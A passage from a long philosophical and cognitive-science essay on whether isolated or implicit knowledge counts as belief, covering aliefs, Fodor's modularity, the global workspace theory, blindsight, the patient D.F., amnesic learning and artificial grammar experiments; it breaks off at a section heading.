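Gendler calls the competing state an *alief*. In a typical alief, something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets off a linked representation, feeling and readiness to move. On the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff, fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler says in a companion paper that beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs in response to changes in habit (quoted in Thompson 2016, *Believe It or Not*).

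One of Gendler's examples is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. An experimenter poured sugar from the same container into two bottles while the participant watched. The participant then labeled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The experimenter sweetened two drinks, one from each bottle. People were reluctant to have the drink sweetened from the "not poison" bottle. Gendler thinks the label triggered an alief about cyanide, despite the word "not".

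Eric Mandelbaum, whose view Neil Levy discusses in *Am I A Racist?*, cites the same experiment to argue instead that many of the states behind such behavior are beliefs. These include implicit attitudes, whose content people cannot directly access and whose influence on their behavior they cannot fully control. In one study he relies on, people would pay extra for a sweater a celebrity had worn, but less if it had since been washed. People have positive associations with clean laundry, so if they were only adding up associations, washing should not have lowered the price. The result makes more sense if they inferred that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind.

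Levy agrees that implicit attitudes take part in some inferences, but he thinks too few for them to be beliefs. He calls them *patchy endorsements*. In a study he cites, participants learned about two unfamiliar groups, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The experimenters then said they had mixed up the groups. Participants reversed their stated opinions, but their implicit attitudes didn't reverse. Levy also takes the "not poison" result as a sign that implicit attitudes ignore negation, and a state that can't distinguish "poison" from "not poison" lacks much of what we expect of a belief.

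Levy has the better reading of the label experiment, but the experiment can't distinguish patchy endorsements from aliefs, because a simple association with the word "poison" would produce the same reluctance. The sweater study is better evidence against simple association, but it doesn't show that the state involved can combine with beliefs about unrelated subjects, which Mandelbaum needs to show if he accepts anything like Stich's test.

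Stammers (2017), in *A patchier picture still*, argues that Levy needs a clear gap between the implicit attitude most responsive to evidence and the belief least responsive to it, and that no such gap exists. Marley-Payne's examples support her. A student may need to read a watertight proof many times before accepting that there are different sizes of infinity, whereas white students who shared a dorm room with a Black student became less biased on implicit measures over their time together. Responsiveness to evidence is therefore a poor basis for a sharp division between beliefs and implicit attitudes.

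Someone may sincerely say that the races are equally intelligent but keep treating Black people as less capable. If the states behind the statement and the behavior are both beliefs, the person has contradictory beliefs, which is how the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker saw such conflicts. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, instead says that the person is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent.

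Saying that a person has contradictory beliefs, or is in between believing and not believing, is not enough to predict what they will do. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Either description could apply to both witnesses' beliefs about the beard, but they would accuse different people. An access table would record this difference but would not settle whether either state is a belief.

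### Temporary and structural isolation

Someone who can't recall a name and someone who can't state a rule of their grammar may both have stored information that they can't currently use in reasoning. A hint may bring back the name, but no hint or amount of concentration will bring the rule to mind. We can call isolation *temporary* if a suitable cue, more attention or some effort would make the information available for reasoning, and *structural* if these would not.

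A cue may supply the information itself. Asking the crossword solver whether "dreamt" ends in "mt" gives away the answer. A fair cue should be useless to someone who never had the information, as "Sal" is to someone who has never heard of Salem.

This condition is not enough, because the shoe-tying example also meets it. Imagining the movements helps only people who have learned to tie their shoes. But they may be forming a new belief by noticing what they do, as the typists do when a finger lands on the N. Thompson stresses Stich's distinction between retrieving a belief and forming one with the help of a subdoxastic state. In both cases the person can then report the information and reason with it, so we can't tell from a successful cue which has happened.

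Correcting a person can help show whether a state is isolated from their other beliefs. When Lewis noticed that his beliefs about the street and the railroad conflicted, he revised them at once. But typists who are told that the N and M keys have been swapped will believe it immediately and probably still hit the old keys until practice changes the habit. This suggests that the new belief and the information that guides the fingers are separate states. Similarly, in the study of the two unfamiliar groups, the correction changed what people said but not their implicit attitudes.

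Cues and corrections also separate cases that otherwise look alike. Marley-Payne describes Ben, who hears that a bridge is closed but sets off for work on his usual route. Marley-Payne groups him with the frightened visitors on the Skywalk, because both act against what they would say. But if a passenger reminded Ben about the bridge, he would presumably turn around, because his belief had only failed to come to mind. Reminding the visitors that the glass is strong doesn't stop them trembling.

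A defender of integration might say that all beliefs can combine in principle, and that only limits of memory and attention prevent them from doing so. Marley-Payne replies that this makes the test depend on how the mind is built. If the mind consists entirely of special-purpose systems, as Peter Carruthers argues, perhaps no state would pass and there would be no beliefs. Testing with cues and corrections avoids this problem because we can observe their effects without first settling how the mind is organized.

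The distinction between temporary and structural isolation is still not sharp. If months of practice count as effort, almost any isolation is temporary, so we have to exclude retraining. Some ordinary beliefs also resist correction, especially when people are attached to them. A stored memory that could never be recalled counts as structurally isolated under the test. This seems acceptable, since it is doubtful that the person still believes what the memory records.

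Implicit attitudes are hard to classify because they respond to some information, such as whether someone has washed the sweater, but not to plain corrections. Levy thinks implicit attitudes are a single kind of state, but he notes that different measures of them correlate poorly. A correction that changes the result on one measure may therefore leave another unchanged, and whether an implicit attitude counts as a belief may vary from one attitude to the next.

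## Why would a mind keep some information in special-purpose systems?

If no cue or correction lets a person use a rule of grammar in reasoning, the cause is probably the structure of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of such a structure in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He divided the mind into *input systems*, which handle perception and language, and *central systems*, which form beliefs and make plans.

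In Fodor's account, the sense organs convert light, sound and other energy into signals that the mind can compute with. Input systems use these signals to infer what is nearby, such as where a table's edges are or which words someone has spoken. They pass their conclusions to the central systems, which determine what a person believes and direct the systems that produce behavior.

Fodor thought that most input systems are *modules*. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) describes a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database. The system that parses speech, for example, would have a grammar of the listener's language in its database, and would consult only this grammar and the incoming sound. Stich's stored rule r would also be in this database.

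According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine features of modules and required a module to have most of them to an appreciable degree. These features include being fast, being impossible to switch off by choice, and being open to damage that spares the rest of the brain's modules. He treated encapsulation, a limit on what information can get into a module, as more or less essential.

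### What gets in and what gets out

A system is *encapsulated* if it can't consult information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works on its input. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has reversed arrowheads whose fins spread out beyond the line. The second line looks longer, even after you have measured both with a ruler. You believe that the lines are equal, but your visual system can't use that belief.

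Fodor compares perception to blinking when a trusted friend jabs a finger toward your eye. You know the friend would never hurt you, but the reflex has no access to that knowledge. He thinks perception draws inferences like thought but, like a reflex, ignores most of what the person believes and wants.

*Limited central access* restricts what information gets out of a system. When you understand a spoken sentence, your language system probably computes representations of its sounds, words and grammatical structure, but only the meaning reaches consciousness. A system could limit what gets in without limiting what gets out, or the reverse, although the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the two limits two sides of the same coin. We can imagine people who could report every step of their visual processing but still couldn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. Conversely, your hunch that someone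 is lying may draw on everything you know about them, even if you can't say how you arrived at it.

Stich's idea of isolation covers limits on both what leaves a system and what enters it. Rule r stays inside the language system, for example, while beliefs don't reach the system that registers disparity. The typists' knowledge of key positions seems to be isolated in both directions.

Limited access matters more than encapsulation for deciding whether a state is a belief. You can reason freely from the fact that one line looks longer than another, even though the system that produced this appearance is encapsulated. But a state that you can't use as a premise doesn't function as a belief, however much your other knowledge influences it.

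### Reasoning that can draw on anything

Fodor argued that central systems can't be encapsulated, because deciding what to believe is too much like science. He thought scientific reasoning has two properties that require access to a great deal of information.

The first property, which he called *isotropy*, is that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to any question. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," he wrote, if we could only think of the connection. In Peter Carruthers's example, solar physics bears on evolutionary theory because the sun's age limits how long life has had to evolve.

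The second property, which Fodor named *Quinean* after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on everything the person believes. Suppose your neighbor said she would be abroad this week, but her lights are on. She may have a timer, have come home early, or have lied to you. All of these fit what you can see, so you have to ask which is simplest and which requires the fewest changes to what you already believe. You can't answer that by checking your beliefs one at a time.

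An encapsulated system can't reason in either way, because it can't reach most of what the person believes. Fodor concluded that the systems that form beliefs are not modules.

Ordinary thinking may be less unified than science, but this seems to be because people reason globally less often than they could, not because their beliefs are stuck in separate modules. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book, the psychologist John Morton remarked that Fodor believed in the integrity of his own belief system, and added that he couldn't say the same of his own. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad weren't well integrated either, but he revised them once he considered them together. This fits Fodor's claim, which is about what could bear on a question rather than what people actually consider.

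Fodor was pessimistic about studying central systems, where anything may affect anything. Researchers can study a module by itself because little else affects it, but they can't isolate part of a central system and expect it to behave normally.

### What isolation is good for

Perception has to be fast, and a system with less information to consult can finish sooner. In one experiment, people matched pictures to a description with 70 percent accuracy when they saw each picture for 125 milliseconds, and with 96 percent accuracy at 167 milliseconds. Fodor thought that an animal in danger of being eaten should accept some false alarms in return for this kind of speed.

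Another reason for encapsulation is that searching everything one knows would take too long. This reason is weaker than it seems, because a system could have access to a lot of information and search only a little of it. The philosopher Richard Samuels makes this point against Carruthers, who argues that a mind could not work fast enough unless each system lacked access to some information.

Isolation also protects perception from expectations and wishes. As Fodor puts it, "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." An animal that expects no predators still needs to see the one in front of it. Slower central systems can then correct the first impression using what the animal already knows. Fodor also had a philosophical motive. If theories thoroughly shaped what we see, people with different theories might share no observations that could settle their disagreements.

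Speed, the effort of searching and protection explain why a module would keep information out, but not why the rest of the mind can't access the information inside it. Fodor's account of what perception is for suggests one reason. The light that reaches your eye from a table changes as you walk around it, although the table stays the same. The visual system removes this variation before passing information about the table to thought, and someone who wants to know where the table is has little use for the intermediate steps.

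Carruthers argues that if other systems relied on a module's inner workings, evolution couldn't change those workings without changing the other systems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that some monitoring mechanism might work equally well whatever it monitored.

Another possibility is that the information is in a form that other processes can't read. In a commentary published with Fodor's article, David Caplan argued that input systems may seem encapsulated only because of the representations they use. Few facts about the world bear on the grammatical structure of a sentence, so even a system with access to all of them could use few. This may help explain why rule r doesn't combine with beliefs about Chomsky, and it fits Mark Richard's suggestion that the rule and the belief are in different forms.

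Caplan's explanation fits the Müller-Lyer illusion less well. The belief that the lines are equal is relevant to judging their length, but the visual system doesn't use it. Perhaps the belief is in a form the visual system can't use, but then that difference in form is itself a barrier.

### Does thought change what people see?

Many experiments seem to show that beliefs and desires affect perception. People say that desirable objects look closer, and what they think an object is affects the color they report in a gray picture of it. In another experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one did.

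The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argue that such results may reflect judgment, memory or attention. People with the heavy ball may have said the target was farther away because they found it harder to hit. In a follow-up study, effort had no effect on the answers of people who were told to go only by how far away the target looked.

Fodor set three conditions for a real counterexample. The influence must come from outside the module's own database, it must change perception rather than a later judgment, and it must affect the system that normally does the perceiving rather than a backup that people use when the signal is poor.

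Speech is a difficult case. When experimenters replace a sound in a recorded sentence with a cough, listeners fill in the missing sound. If the word is "legislatures", the language system could supply the sound from its own vocabulary. But listeners complete "*eel" as "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and as "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". They seem to be using what they know about axles and oranges.

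Fodor attributed this sort of effect partly to a bias in how people respond. He could also say that a backup system handles noisy speech, but people often listen in noisy places, so it is unclear why doing so shouldn't count as normal perception.

The senses also influence one another. If you watch someone say "ga" while hearing a recording of "ba", you are likely to hear "da". Fodor could say that speech perception is a single module that uses both sight and sound. This reply is less plausible for an illusion in which people see two flashes when one flash comes with two beeps, because there is no obvious special-purpose system for combining flashes with beeps.

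Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune to it. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich take this as evidence that experience gradually shapes the visual system, probably during childhood. They add that these differences don't show that a person's current beliefs can change how long the lines look.

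Brain imaging has made it harder to believe that each module has its own brain area. An area that researchers once thought was only for recognizing faces also responds to cars and birds. This counts against one of Fodor's nine features of modules, but it does not refute encapsulation, since two processes could share a brain area and still be unable to use each other's information.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that perception uses some outside information, but much less than the person knows. This is weaker isolation than some of Fodor's examples suggest, but it is enough for Stich's view, since he treated isolation as a matter of degree.

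### How isolated knowledge might become general

Some information seems to start out confined to one skill and later become available for others. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called this process *representational redescription*. Thomas and Johnson (2025), in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism*, trace the idea to a study in which children balanced wooden blocks, some of them heavier at one end, on a thin metal bar.

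Four- and five-year-olds moved each block along the bar by feel until it balanced. Six- and seven-year-olds made more errors because they kept starting at the middle of the block. Eight- and nine-year-olds did well again, and some could explain that a block may be heavier on one side. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the middle group had formed a theory that things balance at their center. If this theory came from the earlier skill, it was a simplified and partly false description of what children could do by feel.

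She found a similar sequence in how French-speaking children use words such as "the" and "a". They began to use the right words between four and five years old. Later they started to notice and correct their own mistakes, and later still they could explain their choices. An eight-year-old explained choosing "the book" by pointing out that there was only one book among the objects.

Karmiloff-Smith proposed four levels of representation. At the *implicit* level, information is part of a procedure, and the child can use it only by running the procedure. At the three *explicit* levels (E-i, E-ii and E-iii), the information becomes increasingly general and flexible, and eventually the child can become conscious of it. Information at level E-i would be more widely usable but not yet reportable, so wide usability and reportability, the two marks of belief that Stich found together, would develop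 at different times.

McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, stresses that Karmiloff-Smith thought success, not failure, sets off redescription. A child must master a skill before redescribing it. The child's behavior may then look the same before and after redescription, even though the representations behind it have changed. To detect the change, a researcher has to set a task that the original procedure can't handle.

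Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a person who doesn't exist. Children aged four to six changed the size or shape of the parts, but drew them in the usual order. Children aged eight to ten also moved parts around or added some from other kinds of things, such as an animal's body. She then asked a new group of eight children, also aged four to six, to draw a man with two heads, expecting them to fail. When the first child began to draw a second head, she thought her hypothesis was wrong. But seven of the eight went on to draw a second body with its own arms and legs. They were unhappy with the result and kept starting again, which suggests that they understood the task but couldn't separate drawing a head from the rest of their procedure for drawing a person.

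### Could a network redescribe what it has learned?

In 1987 James McClelland presented a small neural network that had learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children's answers, the network's depended at first on the number of weights on each side and only later also on their distance from the center. Karmiloff-Smith, who was in the audience, told him that he had perhaps captured the implicit part of the problem but had left out the redescription.

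She and the philosopher Andy Clark developed this criticism in a 1993 paper, *The Cognizer's Innards*. They argued that the networks of the time stopped at a point that children go beyond. Training mixed everything a network learned about a subject into the same weights, so no piece of it could be used separately. They called this "knowledge in the system" that was not yet "knowledge to the system", a contrast Dennett quotes with approval in *Learning and Labeling* (1993).

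In *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) singles out one suggestion for adding the missing step. A network could copy what it had learned, keep the original, and remove the least useful units from the copy. The copy would be less accurate but simpler, so it might be easier for other processes to use. Abrahamsen points out that this was a sketch, not a working design.

Abrahamsen also doubts that children need to create new representations. A child who can draw a person already has concepts of heads, arms and legs. To draw a person without a leg, the child may only need a new process that matches the concept of a leg to the right step in the drawing procedure. Such a general process should help with every skill at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each area develops on its own schedule. Abrahamsen replies that the ages Karmiloff-Smith reported for different areas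 were often close together.

Dennett thought redescription depends on language. A toddler may repeat "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before understanding it. In Dennett's view, such half-understood labels give the child something to store, compare and think about, and later the child can make silent labels too. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suspected the reverse, that people can use language because they can redescribe what they know, and that some animals without language may share this ability.

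None of these accounts explains why some skills are never redescribed. Adults who have spoken their language fluently for decades still can't state most of its grammar, so mastery isn't enough for redescription, even if it is necessary.

McClelland describes later work by Andrew Lampinen that made a network's knowledge easier to manipulate. A pattern of activations determines the weights of a second network that plays a game. Another network can then learn to transform the pattern for a winning strategy into one for a losing strategy, and can do the same for games where it hasn't practiced this. This shows that one network's knowledge can serve as data for another. But Lampinen set up the conversion himself, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children begin to redescribe what they know without being made to.

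### Sharing information through a workspace

Redescription may take years, but people can also make information available in a fraction of a second by noticing it. To explain how, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the mind contains many specialized processors that work in parallel and share information through a *global workspace*. At any moment, only one coalition of processors can put information into the workspace, which then broadcasts it to all the others. In a lecture on the theory, Dehaene (2026) likens these processors to Fodor's modules.

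The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory of the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a network of neurons with long connections, which are especially common in the frontal and parietal cortex. When information enters this network, the person can talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for whatever they are trying to do. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it available in this way.

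The moment when information enters the workspace is called *ignition*. An image shown too briefly to notice causes activity in the visual system that soon dies away. If the person notices the image, activity increases suddenly about 250 milliseconds after it appears, then spreads and sustains itself. An image at the threshold of being noticed sometimes has one effect and sometimes the other, with little in between. This suggests that information enters the workspace either fully or not at all.

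The workspace can hold very little at once. When people concentrate on one thing, they can miss something as obvious as a person in a gorilla suit. Doing one task can also delay their awareness of something else by hundreds of milliseconds. But the workspace lets people do things that the separate processors can't do alone. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), an earlier paper by Dehaene and Naccache, lists three: holding on to information for some time, combining operations in new ways, and starting an intentional action without a prompt.

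A workspace could explain how a mind made of specialized processors can be isotropic, because it lets information from any processor reach all the others. It is less helpful in explaining Fodor's other property, that judgments can depend on a person's beliefs as a whole. To judge which of several explanations is simplest overall, a person has to consider more beliefs than the workspace can hold, so either something else must weigh them or the person must use a rough shortcut.

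The theory also does little to explain why some information never enters the workspace. An image that someone fails to notice may enter if it lasts longer or the person pays attention, but no amount of attention brings in the rules of grammar. Presumably a processor can broadcast only information in a form that other processors can read, and the language system doesn't put its rules into such a form. If so, the rules would need something like redescription before they could enter the workspace.

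Some neuroscientists think the frontal activity reflects monitoring a task and reporting on it, while experience depends mainly on areas toward the back of the brain. This is a serious objection to the workspace as a theory of experience. It matters less for access consciousness, because access consciousness involves reporting and using information.

### Does the mind have a center at all?

Fodor thought the mind has both special-purpose input systems and central systems that can draw on any information. Defenders of *massive modularity* think that special-purpose systems also handle reasoning and planning. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife. They argue that our ancestors had to solve particular problems, such as finding food and mates, and that specialized systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones.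 Samuels replies that a few general-purpose systems might do as well if they could draw on a library of specialized programs.

Carruthers expects the mind to consist of parts that can change separately, because natural selection must be able to improve one part of a complex organism without disrupting the others. But some parts of an organism don't evolve separately. We have two lungs because the body as a whole develops symmetrically, and evolution could not easily change their number without changing much else. The growth of different brain areas also seems to be linked.

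The two sides mean different things by "module". H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition*, use the word for any system specialized for some function, and complain that critics overlook this. Carruthers also requires less than Fodor, whose modules can't use any outside information except their inputs. For Carruthers, there only has to be some outside information that a module can't use. A system could meet this condition and still use most of what the person knows, and Fodor would not call it encapsulated.

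This difference affects Marley-Payne's worry that a mind made up entirely of special-purpose systems might have no beliefs. The worry would be serious if all these systems were closed in both directions. But if modules are as open as Carruthers allows, many systems could use information stored in one of them, and that information could therefore be integrated enough to count as belief. People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines can bet that they are equal, explain the illusion to a child or correct a textbook that gets it wrong, even though one line still looks longer to them.

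## What is the evidence for isolated knowledge in people and animals?

If some information is available only to special-purpose systems, we should be able to find people who act on information they can't report or reason from. The typists seem to be an everyday example. Most of the other evidence comes from people with brain damage, laboratory learning tasks and animals.

Experimenters have mainly tested what people can report, and the usual definitions of implicit memory reflect this. The psychologist Paul Reber (2013) observes that researchers generally define it either as memory without conscious awareness of what was learned or as memory that doesn't depend on the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that supports conscious memory. Neither definition mentions reasoning, so we have to look for evidence about reasoning in the details of the experiments.

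### Blindsight

The most studied blindsight patient, G.Y., lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. But under some conditions, when something moves in his blind area and he has to choose between two directions, he is almost always right.

Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that patients like G.Y. do see these things consciously, but so poorly that they don't call it seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which treats separately how well people can tell a stimulus from background noise and how willing they are to say they saw one. On each trial the visual system produces a signal, and people say they saw something only if its strength exceeds a threshold called their *criterion*. If they are instead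 asked which of two time intervals contained the stimulus, they can pick the one with the stronger signal, even if neither signal exceeded the criterion.

A reluctance to say yes can make someone seem much less sensitive than they are. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the average signal with a stimulus and without one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is 0 for someone with no bias and positive for someone reluctant to say yes. On the standard assumptions, a person whose d′ and c are both 2 will correctly choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus about 92 percent of the time, but will say yes to only 16 percent of stimuli when asked about each one. Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y.'s criterion was about 2 when he answered yes or no, and about 0 when he chose between intervals.

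G.Y.'s responses also depend on the instructions. When experimenters told him to press a button if he saw a bright spot, he hardly ever pressed it for spots in the blind area. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he pressed it for spots in much of that area.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that being aware that something happened doesn't explain how a patient can tell what it was. They cite an experiment that used weaker stimuli on G.Y.'s sighted side so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the sighted side and 3 percent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his blind-side answers, so he wasn't just being more cautious on that side. But his bets there were less closely related to whether he was right on each trial.

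Phillips thinks that equal scores can come from different experiences. A color-blind person can recognize a stop light by its position, while someone who can't perceive shapes can recognize it by its color. G.Y. may therefore have had good reason to use a different criterion on each side. Michel and Lau find it ad hoc to explain the difference in his reports by supposing that he had experiences he didn't acknowledge.

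A different experiment, by Persaud and Cowey, is more relevant to isolation. They showed G.Y. a striped patch in either the upper or the lower part of his blind area, and asked him either where it was or where it was not. With a high-contrast patch, he chose its actual location 64 percent of the time when asked where it was, and 62 percent when asked where it was not. If he could have used the information equally well for both tasks, the second figure would have been about 36 percent.

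It seems the information could guide one response but could not combine with a simple instruction to do the opposite. Phillips suggests instead that G.Y. may have chosen the location with the stronger signal by default and switched to the other only when he thought he saw the patch. Since he rarely thought he saw anything, he would have answered both questions in much the same way.

Phillips also rejects the example of the thirsty patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water. These patients can't perceive the shapes of objects in the blind area, and people reach for a glass only if they think it's there. He adds that a patient who deliberately picks an answer is already using the information for a voluntary action.

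Blindsight is good evidence that people can fail to report information they use, at least for faint or motionless stimuli. The evidence that they can't reason with this information is weaker, because a reluctance to say yes could explain much of that evidence.

### A patient who could post a card

The brain-damaged patient in Elga and Rayo's access table closely resembles a woman known as D.F. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her. Afterward, she could still see colors and textures fairly well, but she could no longer recognize objects by their shape. In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) reported that she nevertheless guided her hand and fingers accurately toward objects whose size, shape and orientation she couldn't perceive.

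*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes the best-known tests. When D.F. posted a card through a tilted slot, her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it started moving, although she couldn't report the slot's angle in words or by turning the card to match it. When she reached for blocks, she opened her finger and thumb wider for wider blocks. But when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them was unrelated to the actual width.

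D.F. had trouble putting what she saw into words, and she also couldn't keep the information for later. If experimenters showed her a block, took it away and asked her to pretend to pick it up two seconds later, her grip no longer matched the block's width. Healthy people's grip still matches after 30 seconds. Her memory in general was not the problem. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) points out that she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry.

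She also had trouble combining two pieces of visual information. When she tried to put a T-shaped object through a T-shaped slot, she succeeded about half the time. On the other trials she was almost always off by about 90 degrees, which suggests she could use the direction of only one edge at a time.

Milner and Goodale explained these results by proposing two visual pathways. The *dorsal* pathway runs toward the top of the brain and guides actions, while the *ventral* pathway runs along the lower part and supports perception and memory. D.F.'s damage was mainly in the ventral pathway. Patients with damage to the dorsal pathway seemed to have the opposite problem, called *optic ataxia*. They could recognize objects but reached for them inaccurately.

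Later studies made this contrast less clear. D.F. also had damage in her dorsal pathway and made large errors when pointing at things in her peripheral vision, where optic ataxia patients also have most difficulty. Whitwell and colleagues report that she was slightly but significantly worse at posting cards than 20 healthy people, although the gap between what she could do and what she could perceive was far larger than theirs. In *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory* (2017), Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh conclude that the two conditions do not cleanly separate perception from action. They think the experiments separate perception only from the most automatic parts of action.

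These objections are about how the brain divides its work. Even if the two pathways overlap a great deal, D.F. may still have had information that she could use only for grasping.

Another objection is that D.F. learned how wide to open her hand by touch rather than by sight. Thomas Schenk had her reach for blocks that she saw in a mirror, with nothing behind the mirror to touch, and her grip no longer matched their width. Whitwell and colleagues repeated the experiment with a block of constant width behind the mirror. She couldn't learn the width of the block she saw by touching this one, but her grip matched it again. They think people who grasp at nothing are only pretending to grasp, which D.F. couldn't do without perceiving the block.

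*Card posting does not rely on visual orientation* (Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues, 2021) raises a more serious problem for our purposes. People judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. In three experiments with healthy students, this bias appeared when they matched a card to the angle of a slot, but not when they posted it. The bias also didn't appear when they had to wait a second before posting the card without being able to see the slot. A defender of the two pathways could explain the first posting result by saying that the dorsal pathway is free of the bias. The result after the delay is harder to explain this way, because the theory also holds that people rely on the ventral pathway when they act from memory.

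Hesse and colleagues suggest that people post a card by keeping its edges away from the edges of the slot, which doesn't require knowing the slot's angle. If so, D.F. may have known, in some sense, where the slot's edges were relative to her hand without having any hidden knowledge of the angle, which is what the researchers asked her about. Her grasping is better evidence of hidden knowledge, although she might have aimed her finger and thumb at two separate edges without representing the distance between them.

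D.F. thus fails to report the information and, in a few tasks, fails to use it in any other way. But before we conclude that a person has isolated knowledge of a fact, we have to check that the successful behavior depends on that fact.

### Learning without remembering the lessons

People with amnesia can get better at a task without remembering that they practised it. Reber, Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Dissociable properties of memory systems*, tested this with a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from clues that are right only some of the time. For example, they may forecast rain or sunshine from a few cards with shapes on them. Remembering what happened on one trial helps little, because the same cards may lead to a different outcome on the next.

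Eight amnesic patients learned the task as quickly as 16 people without amnesia, but did worse than them on new tests that required using what they had learned more flexibly. Another 20 people without amnesia rated whether the test questions merely recreated the training conditions. Their ratings are useful because people can sometimes answer a question that looks new to an experimenter by repeating what they practised.

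The patients had trouble describing the training, and they also couldn't use what they had learned as well as other people when the task changed, even though it had improved their predictions. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing integration directly.

However, people without amnesia probably learned the task in two ways. They gradually became better at predicting, as the patients did, and they also consciously remembered some of the trials. They may have used these memories to answer the new questions. If so, their success doesn't show that what they learned gradually was more flexible than what the patients learned. The new questions may also have been harder, and knowledge that is weak but not isolated could be enough to answer a familiar question but not a difficult one.

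A similar result comes from a task in which the experimenter repeatedly shows the same pairs of objects until the person reliably picks the one in each pair that always earns a reward. Monkeys with damage to the medial temporal lobe learn these pairs normally, but earlier studies of amnesic people had mixed results, possibly because people try to memorize the answers. BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought* reports on a 2005 study by Bayley, Frascino and Squire in which amnesic patients mastered the pairs but then failed a changed version of the task.

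This failure is harder to blame on weak knowledge, because the patients had mastered the original task. The changed task also required little reasoning, since someone who believes a particular object is correct can use that belief however the experimenter presents the object. The patients seem to have learned what to do when they saw a pair, rather than a fact about each object that they could use elsewhere.

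Parkinson's disease can cause the opposite problem to amnesia. In one experiment, Parkinson's patients remembered their training on a prediction task but failed to learn the task, while amnesic patients learned it but remembered little of the training. This makes it less likely that gradual learning is just a weaker form of conscious memory.

### Artificial grammars

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber began to study how people learn invented grammars. *Implicit Learning, Bilingualism, and Dyslexia* describes the usual method. People first study strings of letters, often by trying to memorize them. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were, and asks them to pick out the new strings that follow the same rules. People do better than chance but can't fully state the rules.

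A simple grammar of this kind might require every string to have an M, then one or more X's, then a V, with an optional R at the end. MXV and MXXXVR would follow the rules, but MVX would not. The grammars in real experiments allow more routes from the first letter to the last, which makes the rules much harder to guess.

Reber thought that people unconsciously learn the abstract rules. Abrams and Reber (1988) write that, on the standard view of implicit learning, people learn automatically and without awareness, and acquire abstract knowledge of rules.

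But people may have learned something much simpler than the grammar, such as which pairs of letters (MX, for example) occurred often in the strings they studied. They could then reject a new string because it contains an unfamiliar pair. *Implicit learning of artificial grammatical structures after inferior frontal cortex lesions* raises this possibility about some studies of patients with brain damage, in which the incorrect strings may have contained new pairs or new repetitions. This also weakens the evidence that people can't report what they learned. A person who can't state the grammar may be able to say that MX looked familiar, and may have relied only on that familiarity.

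One way to test Reber's view is to keep the rules and change the letters. In the example above, replacing M with B, X with F, V with K and R with L turns MXXVR into BFFKL. Knowing that MX is a common pair then doesn't help. Researchers have reported that healthy adults can transfer what they learn even between letters and color patterns, as *Dual-modality impairment of implicit learning of letter-strings versus color-patterns* notes.

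Transfer shows that people remember more than particular pairs of letters. It doesn't show that they have learned the whole grammar, because they may have noticed only something like a tendency for the second symbol to repeat, as it does in both MXXVR and BFFKL.

Knowledge can be abstract and still be isolated. In Stich's example, a speaker applies a stored rule of grammar to sentences they have never heard, but can't use it to draw conclusions about Chomsky. Similarly, someone who can judge strings of new letters has applied what they learned to new material, but only for the same purpose. Artificial grammar experiments therefore show at most that people can't fully report what they have learned, and provide little evidence about whether they can reason with it.

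An experimenter could find that out by adding a premise. Suppose you have learned the grammar above and are told that a machine jams whenever it prints a letter that the grammar allows twice in a row. If you believe that X can repeat, you should be able to infer that X will jam the machine. But you could also find the answer by imagining a few strings and noticing which ones feel right. You would then be reasoning from a belief you had just formed by watching yourself, as the typists did when they mimed on the keyboard picture.

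### Finding a corner in a room

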